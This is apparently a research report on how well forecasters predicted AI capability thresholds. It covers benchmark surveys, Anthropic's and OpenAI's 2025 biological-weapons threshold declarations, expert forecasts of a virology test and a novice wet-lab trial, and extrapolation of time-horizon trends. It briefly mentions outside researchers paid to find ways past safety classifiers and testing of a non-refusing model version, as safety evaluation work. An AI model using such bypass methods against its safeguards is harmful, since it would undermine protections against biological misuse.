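| Benchmark | Task | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues in Python | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
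| Cybench | Professional hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Three of the starting scores changed while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%, which had a large effect on the forecasts. According to Binksmith and colleagues, o3 had already beaten earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who responded after the announcement gave forecasts that were somewhat too high. The nearly perfect forecast of 40% therefore combines early forecasts that were far too low with later ones that were a little too high, and a different mix of early and late respondents would have made it less accurate.

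On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was seven points too high. Respondents reasoned, sensibly, that developers optimise heavily for this benchmark, that coding suits reasoning models, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, also overestimated the score. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best model reached 74.5%.

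The biggest error was on Cybench, and it was in the opposite direction. The median forecast was 62%, but the best model reached 82%. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, so the outdated record could account for about half of the error.

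Epoch AI suggests two other causes, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. Some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend and said only that the benchmark looked hard. Many expected developers not to disclose high scores, since a good result on a hacking test would invite scrutiny, but they were wrong in this case. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took the survey, notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks (82%) that Anthropic had set up from the benchmark's original 40. However, Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold, and forecasters who expect under-reporting might be more accurate where a high score does bring a formal obligation.

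Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Over many questions, about 80% of well-calibrated forecasters' intervals should contain the result. About 87% did on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The lowest share was for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where fewer than 58% of intervals contained the result. The median forecast of $16 billion was well below the actual $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

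The survey's forecasts of benchmark scores and of OpenAI's risk ratings aren't quite comparable, so they don't establish that people can forecast benchmarks but not declarations. A median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is a best guess at the score, while a 30% chance of a High rating is a probability, and is consistent with that rating occurring. Epoch AI's explanation for the weaker forecasts of real-world effects is that respondents had less good data to extrapolate. This applies even more strongly to OpenAI's ratings, which stay at Medium until the company changes them and so don't show a gradual trend as benchmark scores can.

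Even an accurate benchmark forecast may not help much in predicting when a model will cross a developer's threshold. Respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, where the question was resolved by Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 on five of the seven tasks. Yet Google had judged that model well below its alert level for AI research. A forecaster who knew the score a year in advance would still have needed to know where Google would set its alert level.

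### Metaculus and Cotra

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, hosted copies of the survey's questions. Forecasters there could update their forecasts after January 2025, which might have made the copies more informative than the survey, but hardly anyone took part. The copy of the weapons question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), opened on 4 December 2024. At one point its combined forecast was 40%, from nine people, with a range of 25% to 65%. At another point Metaculus showed 10%.

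If the question is scored as Yes, as it was in the survey, a 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is better than the survey's 0.49, while a 10% forecast gets 0.81, which is much worse. Forecasters also had little reason to update their answers after May 2025, when the organisers said the question would be void.

The other copies drew just as few forecasters. On Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* page, three people gave a combined forecast of 60% for cybersecurity, the same as the survey's median, and four gave 50% for persuasion. One more forecaster can move either figure by many points, so these numbers are a poor check on the survey.

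Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and finished third. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she "did fine" on the OpenAI risk questions. She had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. Her good result and the median's bad one are both weak evidence about skill at predicting threshold crossings, because they rest on three resolved questions, two of which were about Medium.

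### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. They seem to have dropped the questions about risk levels, because the AI Futures Project described the survey as covering benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, and didn't mention risk levels or thresholds. Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 don't include any thresholds either. She predicted measures with an existing trend, such as METR's time horizon and AI revenue, along with particular tasks that AI might manage and a few extreme events. If the new survey leaves out thresholds, there will be no comparable set of forecasts for the cybersecurity declarations that OpenAI made in 2026.

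The organisers learned to include rules for changing measurements in their 2026 questions, which are copied on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* switches to METR's new set of tasks if METR replaces the old one with a clear successor of comparable difficulty. Another question, on a benchmark of research problems from inside OpenAI, resolves as ambiguous if the company publishes no results in 2026. The 2025 question about weapons ratings needed a similar rule. The organisers could have prevented the argument over its outcome by stating in advance that a High rating under any successor framework would count.

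Some later threshold questions are more specific. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, about AI self-improvement, names version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from 15 April 2025, and quotes its definition of the threshold, so it is clear what forecasters are predicting. But the question still resolves on what OpenAI reports, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework again. Once it does, the company might never say whether a model meets the 2025 definition, and somebody will have to decide whether a rating under the new text counts.

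## The biological weapons thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI declared in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both declared in 2025 that a model had crossed a biological weapons threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards in May. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code to carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. Both declarations were precautionary, so the dates mark when each company stopped ruling out that its model could help a novice work towards a biological weapon.

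### What the companies had seen

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons for the company's decision but leaves out details of the feared attacks to avoid encouraging anyone. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some outside specialists who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 reported that its performance was different in kind from anything they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested at the same time, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

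Anthropic also ran a trial of how well people could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon with and without Opus 4. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, reports that people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, while Anthropic had set its level of concern at five times. The control group scored 25%, which would put the level of concern at 125%, an oddity Epoch AI had pointed out. The post infers that the scale must run past 100%, since otherwise no model could have reached the level of concern.

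Anthropic judged the result low enough for the risk to be acceptable but too high to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The result was about half the level that Anthropic had said would worry it, so a forecaster who had seen only that number might well have expected no declaration.

Anthropic's May report describes the threshold in two slightly different ways. The body refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while a footnote refers to help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that helps with only one of these steps would meet the second description but not necessarily the first.

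OpenAI had weaker evidence. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI tested a version trained not to refuse requests, which scored no higher than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. This version was better than any earlier model at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates.

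In April, OpenAI had reported that o3, a reasoning model from the same family, scored 43% on the protocol test, slightly above the median scientist, and had judged o3 to be below High. By July, it had lowered o3's score to below the median scientist's after further work to remove contamination, which happens when a model can look up answers online. OpenAI still raised its classification despite the lower score.

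The agent's real advantage was in research that requires finding and combining many sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions of this kind, and it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the newer model in the comparison, but its specialists also noticed that the agent could handle several parts of a task in one go.

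OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts use the unrestricted version for three to five hours each. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The threshold is about novices, so this is rather weak evidence that the model crossed it.

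OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that improvements since then, though each looked minor by itself, could together take a model across. That is a sensible way to run a safety programme, and NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment of OpenAI's approach, praises the company for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence. But this approach gives forecasters nothing to watch for. As far as the published tests show, the agent passed no mark in July that o3 had missed in April, and the classification changed because OpenAI judged that the small improvements were now enough.

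### How much notice the developers gave

Both companies had warned that a crossing was coming.

| Warning | Date | Time before the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI, with Deep Research | 25 February 2025 | 142 days (4.7 months) |
| OpenAI, with o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI, in a post on biology | 18 June 2025 | 29 days |

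By Anthropic's later account, its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* noted that the model had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons and warned that future models would soon be near or across the threshold. The warning proved correct with the next major release.

However, Anthropic itself helped make the warning come true. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic said this let it test and refine the protections before it needed them. Staff who knew of the decision could predict the activation of ASL-3 with near certainty, whatever the tests found, while outsiders had only the warning's "soon" to guide them.

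OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning with Deep Research was longer-range and harder to use. It referred to "the near future", but in April OpenAI judged its next major release, o3 and o4-mini, to be below High and repeated the warning almost word for word.

By June OpenAI was more definite. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that the company expected upcoming models to reach High, and Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that executives had told the outlet the same. ChatGPT agent came out 29 days later. OpenAI was presumably already testing it in June, so the statement was closer to advance notice of a decision than to a forecast.

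These warnings cannot be assigned Brier scores because neither company gave a probability or a deadline. They would also have been hard to get wrong, since "the near future" would still have seemed a fair description if OpenAI had declared the crossing in February 2026. Judging how reliable such warnings are requires knowing how often developers give them and no crossing follows, and two companies over half a year provide too few cases to tell.

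The notice was long enough mainly because the work had started earlier. Anthropic was already preparing for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it needed the safeguards. It tested its new classifiers for dangerous requests and answers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, paying outside researchers to look for ways past them. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also had more than 100 security controls against theft of the model by then. OpenAI had put early versions of its protections on o3, which didn't require them. A company starting from nothing in February would have struggled to finish this work by May.

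### What outsiders expected

Metaculus has a set of questions, called Risk Threshold Forecasting, about when developers will first report that a model has reached particular levels in their safety frameworks. The questions opened in late June and early July 2025 and cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels for biological weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. They are the closest thing to a public forecast of threshold dates, but almost nobody answered them. The question on OpenAI's cybersecurity levels has one forecaster, and the question on Anthropic's AI research thresholds has two.

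Metaculus' question on OpenAI's biological and chemical levels, *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved …* (2025), also had one forecaster, who predicted that OpenAI would first report reaching High on 14 April 2026. OpenAI declared the crossing 16 days after the question opened, almost nine months before that date. Metaculus still showed the same forecast on 2 October and on 16 November, four months after the declaration.

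The forecaster most likely entered a date and never revisited it. A more charitable explanation is that the forecaster read the question strictly. It is about OpenAI reporting that a system "has achieved" High, and OpenAI had said only that it would treat the agent as High, so on that reading the threshold was still uncrossed in November. But the question is meant to identify when safeguards have to be in place, and it would miss that moment if it ignored precautionary designations.

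A median date means that the forecaster sees a 50% chance of a crossing by that day, so half of all crossings should come before their median dates. How wrong the April date was therefore depends on how the forecaster spread the rest of the probability. If the daily chance of a crossing was constant from the day the question opened, a median 287 days away implies about a 4% chance in the first 16 days (1 − 2^(−16/287) ≈ 0.04). That was too low for someone who had read OpenAI's post of 18 June, but one forecast by one person isn't enough to judge how well forecasters can do.

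Forecasts on the Metaculus copy of AI Digest's question about OpenAI and weapons were slightly better. On 22 January, six forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 27% chance of High by the end of 2025. Metaculus later showed 40%, but that forecast dates from 8 July, nine days before the declaration, and by then the organisers already planned to void the question.

Other platforms had trouble with the wording too. *AI and Biological Risk*, which came out after both declarations, quotes a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025. Anthropic had been running Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections since May, but had never determined that the model required them. The 37% is best read as the chance that a judge would count this as announcing an ASL-3 system, which has little to do with biology.

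The post's own forecasts are about capability, which makes them more interesting and harder to score. Its author divides the danger into four levels, depending on whether the user is an expert or a novice and whether the weapon is known or novel. The median dates are as follows:

| Ability | Median date |
|---|---|
| Help experts obtain and use known weapons | Already passed |
| Help novices obtain and use known weapons | Late 2025 |
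| Help experts develop novel weapons | Late 2026 |
| Help novices develop novel weapons | Early 2028 |

The second row corresponds to the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI declared in 2025. The author already knew of these declarations and quotes from both companies' documents, so the row's date of "late 2025", about half a year after them, was not a prediction of when they would come. The author claimed that models had probably not reached this level yet and were at most a few months away, citing a test on which o3 beat most virologists, Anthropic's planning trial, and OpenAI's remark about being on the cusp. The author also notes that *AI 2027* expected an AI that could substantially help terrorists at about the same time.

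Nobody has established when models reached the level, so the forecast cannot be scored precisely. Anthropic made a firmer judgement than either declaration in spring 2026, about Claude Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on Anthropic's policy, the company considered this model likely to have crossed the threshold for known weapons, because it could provide specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time. By that judgement, the post's forecast of late 2025 was a few months early. But a developer can recognise an ability only after a model has it, so the forecast could still be exactly right. It could also be half a year late, if Opus 4 had the ability that Anthropic could not rule out.

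### The next level

The post's author found few tests of how much models help experts, so the date for helping experts with novel weapons is based on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every four months. Two more doublings would bring it to roughly eight hours by April 2026. The horizon for 80% reliability has usually been about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it would take another two doublings, until December 2026, to reach eight hours. The author assumes that a model which can reliably do a day's expert work could help a biologist design something new.

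The forecast depends mostly on that last step, and the evidence for it is poor. The post calls time horizons "at best very weak proxies" for biological risk. A model that fixes software can run its code to see whether it works, while a biologist may wait weeks for a result and then not know why the experiment failed. The post also says it is unclear what "significant" help to an expert would mean, and no trend can show where a company will draw that line.

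Forecasters on Metaculus gave later dates. Three people answered Metaculus' CBRN-4 question, *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed …* (2025), and their combined estimate was 16 October 2027. Only one person forecast OpenAI's biological levels, choosing 16 August 2027 for Critical. *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, a Manifold market on the safeguards level above ASL-3, gave a 50% chance "before H1 2028" and 48% "before H2 2028". These prices are inconsistent because a later deadline cannot have a lower probability, so either the market had too few traders to correct them or nobody chose to.

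None of these dates has arrived, and the question about CBRN-4 may never get a proper answer. In 2026 Anthropic replaced that threshold, which concerned state weapons programmes, with one for novel chemical and biological weapons, called CB-2 in its system cards. CB-1 covers known weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic then reworded CB-2 in May. The old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas the new wording requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing such specialists sounds harder than assisting a team, so someone who had forecast a date under the old wording would be right to push it back.

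Anthropic has so far concluded, with varying confidence, that its models do not cross CB-2. Even in May 2025, when it ruled out CBRN-4 for Claude Opus 4, the evidence was mixed. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, some Claude models scored above the rule-out thresholds for that level on certain computational biology tasks, partly because they already knew answers they were supposed to work out. A single expert did the hands-on probing for that level. Later in the year, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross CBRN-4 either.

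The hardest CB-2 judgement was on Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, but called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, in July, and Claude Opus 5.5, in September, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise that CB-2 describes.

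Only the few models that are more capable than all earlier ones matter much for forecasting a crossing. Anthropic concluded in its May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 in June, and considered that model's help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons to be limited. A forecaster who counts every release will therefore overestimate the number of chances for a crossing.

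Anthropic's standard for declaring a threshold crossed has moved far since Opus 4, as its treatment of Mythos 5 shows. Under its 2025 policy, doubt alone was enough for a declaration. Version 3.0 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall risk (see *Section 2* of the notes on Anthropic's policy). In June 2026, Anthropic recorded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, despite considerable doubt. Under the 2025 rules, the same evidence might well have led to a precautionary designation. In that case, the dates that Metaculus forecasters gave while those rules were in force would have been more than a year too late.

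gentic.news, an AI news site, reports that Anthropic nevertheless introduced protective measures for both CB-1 and CB-2 with Mythos 5. The article argues that gaps in measurement push verdicts towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would push them towards caution instead. There is something to this. When the tests can't settle the matter, a company that needs evidence of a crossing will tend to report none. The cost in safety may be modest as long as Anthropic adds the protections anyway, but the declaration is then no longer a reliable sign of when it thought stronger protections were warranted. A forecast question about those protections would have resolved in June. The question about the threshold is still open.

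OpenAI does not seem to have declared any model Critical in biology. The experts who probed ChatGPT agent for help with novel threats rated none of their sessions at that level. They found that the model could pull together published work but added little to the design of something new and feasible. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025, again describing this as a precaution. In 2026, it did the same for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which scored 63.2% on a benchmark called Labwork Bench, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The High label has thus covered both a model that was barely on the cusp of that level and one that is considerably better at biology, so readers can't tell from the label how close a model is to Critical.

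## Expert forecasts of a virology test and of a laboratory trial

The biological thresholds concern how much a model helps people, but much of the evidence that developers had when they declared crossings in 2025 came from tests of models working without people. To date a crossing from such tests, a forecaster has to predict both how fast scores will rise and how much a high-scoring model helps a beginner in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of experts on each question. The first panel expected models to take years longer than they did to match leading virologists on a test, while the second expected models to help beginners much more than they did.

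### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about laboratory methods and what has gone wrong in an experiment. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, developed the test and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image.

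*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format they used for this and similar tests. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model must identify all the correct ones. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time would get the whole question right only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), so even specialists score low. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and Zhang and colleagues note that the leading model beat 94% of the virologists.

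The survey's threshold was higher than the average virologist's performance. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME, and had 68 respondents. They were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, respondents estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised that estimate for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some new capability, and forecast when the capabilities would arrive.

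The median respondent expected that models would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the virology test until after 2030. Most experts thought the capabilities in the survey would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040.

o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The researchers established this by running what they call a baselining study, in which they measured how well people did on the test so that they had something to compare the models with. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that they did so because respondents had attached so much risk to this scenario. With only five teams, the bar depended heavily on who took part, and a stronger team might have stayed ahead for another model or two. The Institute also plotted the forecasts as dates when AI would *outperform* the team, while it describes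 o3 as *matching* it, so a strict judge might have waited for the next model. Neither point could account for an error of five years or more.

TIME reports that respondents did not know SecureBio was already testing models for this capability, and the researchers seem to have measured the human teams only after the survey. Respondents therefore had to guess how well models and the best virologists performed, as well as how fast the gap was closing. Part of their error probably came from misjudging current performance. AI Digest's respondents, who forecast in the same winter, had a starting score for each benchmark, and their largest error was on the benchmark whose starting score was out of date.

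But the missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the Institute thinks that by then models probably also performed strongly on long-form questions about creating biological threats, another of the 13 capabilities. The superforecasters judged the pace of progress no better than the biologists did.

The experts also treated a test score as about as alarming as the help to novices that it is supposed to indicate. Their median estimate of the probability of an epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if models matched the top team on the test. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, which is much closer to the help that the thresholds describe, the median was 1.25%. These answers can be consistent, since the difference is small and a model that matched the virologists in early 2026 would have successors by 2028.

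### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that measured that help directly. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. These included o3, which had matched the virologists, and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3 in May 2025.

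Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Their five tasks stood in for parts of the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence and did not involve dangerous pathogens. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Before the trial, the researchers registered its main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

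Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the group with AI ahead. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Because so few people finished, the researchers ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that it helped at all. This estimate deserves less trust than a preregistered one, because researchers have more freedom to choose a flattering method after the fact, but it draws on far more data than nine people's successes.

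### Superforecasters and virologists

Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts of the Institute's second panel in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists forecast the success rate in each group of the trial. The table gives their median forecasts and the rates the trial's designers had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The last column divides the rate with AI by the rate without it.

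| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 1.98 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, virologists were furthest off, and biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small, and none of the differences that the Institute tested was statistically significant. However, the same ranking appeared in more than 75% of the samples drawn at random from the forecasts. The 15 most accurate people on a broader score covering 12 questions were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts.

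However, the thresholds concern the difference that AI makes, which the virologists forecast rather well. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a factor of about 1.33, which is close to the later estimate of 1.42 and nearer to the observed ratio than any other group's forecast. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to how much uplift individual forecasters expected. The virologists overestimated how many beginners would succeed at all, perhaps because people who have done this work for years may find it hard to imagine how much can go wrong for someone who hasn't. The trial's designers also overestimated beginners, although they had run pilots and consulted experts.

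Underestimating how hard the tasks were accounts for more than half of the whole panel's error. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, and the result was 5.2%. If the median forecaster had known that the true rate without AI was 6.6% and had still expected AI to multiply it by 2.25, the forecast would have been about 15%. So roughly 12 of the 22 points of error came from underestimating the difficulty, and 10 from overestimating how much AI would help. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of interventions in social science.

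### Where the help gets lost

Zhang and colleagues gave beginners access to AI models from the same period, including o3 and Opus 4, but had the beginners answer questions and solve problems on a computer. Across eight sets of biology tasks, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts without AI for four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them.

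The lowest plausible factor for accuracy on questions, 2.63, is just above the highest plausible factor for success in a typical laboratory task, 2.62. The two can't be compared strictly, because accuracy and laboratory success are different measures. The question-based study was also smaller, with only 57 participants, and less tightly controlled. Ten people without a scientific background did all its multiple-choice and written tasks.

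Beginners using the models often did worse on written tests than the models alone, so some of the models' ability was lost even without laboratory work. The laboratory trial suggests several reasons for the rest of the loss. Experts write the test questions in technical language that already identifies the problem, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, which required specialised analysis, and participants with AI asked for the right materials no more often than the others did. Although most of the virology test involves interpreting images, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is a better way to learn manual techniques.

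In SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write that it is "an open question" how test scores translate into danger, and they list the question among the organisation's main subjects for 2026.

The Institute's second panel seems to have given the test less weight than the first panel said it would. The first panel raised its median estimate for a large epidemic in 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that models matched the top team. By the time of the second survey, o3 had done so and the result was public, yet the median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. This is a reason to doubt forecasts about how people will react to a future test score, though it doesn't prove that anyone failed to follow through, since the panels had different members and some may not have heard of the result.

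These errors partly cancel when forecasters estimate the date of a threshold crossing. One forecaster could expect models to match top virologists on the test in 2031 and to give novices serious help immediately afterwards. Another could correctly expect models to match the virologists in 2025, but think the help would take six more years. Both would predict serious help in 2031, and if it arrived then, they would look equally skilled. Only forecasts of the separate steps, such as the two that the Institute collected, can show which forecaster understood the process.

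### Old models, few participants and a hard target

The trial used models that are now more than a year old, which is a good reason not to apply its result to current ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer AI tools for biology that make fewer of the errors that held participants back. The models' age does not excuse the forecasts, though, because the panel was predicting how much the models of mid-2025 would help.

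The trial's small numbers are a more serious problem, but only for some of the conclusions. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16.2%, it would have been less than half a percent. The forecasts for the AI group were therefore too high, and chance does not plausibly explain the gap. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the internet group, where the forecast was 12%, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

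The objection is right about the ratio. The researchers calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people succeeded without AI. The panel's implied ratio of 2.25 is within both the confidence interval for the core tasks and the range for a typical task, though near the top of each. Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than expected, which is probably true, but the trial shows much more clearly that the work was harder than expected.

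Critics could also say that completing all three core tasks in eight weeks was too strict a target, since a trial can't show much difference when nearly everyone in both groups fails. AI looks more helpful when the targets are easier. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People who get further in eight weeks might well finish if they had six months.

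Even on cell culture, where more than half of the beginners succeeded without AI, AI raised the success rate by only a quarter. The trial was lenient in other ways. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, never required participants to combine the tasks into one project, and lowered the target for one task after the trial, before they knew which group each participant had been in. A threshold for making a weapon covers every step of the work, so a measure that counts only people who complete several steps is closer to that threshold than one that gives credit for partial progress.

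These results do not show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to declare crossings in 2025. Both had said that they could not rule out serious help to novices, and a trial whose upper limit is a factor of 2.6 would not have ruled it out either. The researchers published their results in February 2026, too late to inform either company's decision. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 nine months earlier and had since released Opus 4.6. A developer that has to decide about a release within weeks will rely on tests and experts' impressions. Test scores are therefore a better guide than laboratory trials to when a developer will declare a crossing, even though trials come much closer to measuring what the threshold describes.

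Three months after the first round of the second survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate for a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, and the middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 participants, one more success would raise the rate by about the width of that range. The forecasters may have overcorrected, because they now agree closely on slow progress after seeing a single trial with nine successes. The Institute's first panel also expected slow progress, and o3's performance proved it wrong within months.

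## Turning a capability trend into a crossing date

Instead of relying on a panel's judgement, a forecaster can measure how fast some ability has been growing and extend the line. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of the ability, such as a benchmark score or the length of the tasks that a model can complete.
2. Fit a trend to the results of past models.
3. Decide which value of the measure corresponds to the threshold.
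4. Calculate when the trend reaches that value.

The second step takes the most mathematics, but the third can move the date just as far.

### From doublings to days

METR's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that a model completes half the time) suits this procedure because it has grown roughly exponentially. The UK's AI Security Institute applies the same idea to hacking tasks. If the horizon doubles every D days, the wait until it reaches a target is:

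wait = D × log₂(target ÷ current value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. Getting from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings (to 10, 20 and 40), so the wait is three times D.

METR's long-run trend is a doubling about every seven months, or 207 days. For models released since 2024, its estimate is 89 days.

| Doubling time | 5 to 40 hours | 40 to 160 hours | 5 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
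| 207 days | 621 days | 414 days | 1,035 days |
| 89 days | 267 days | 178 days | 445 days |

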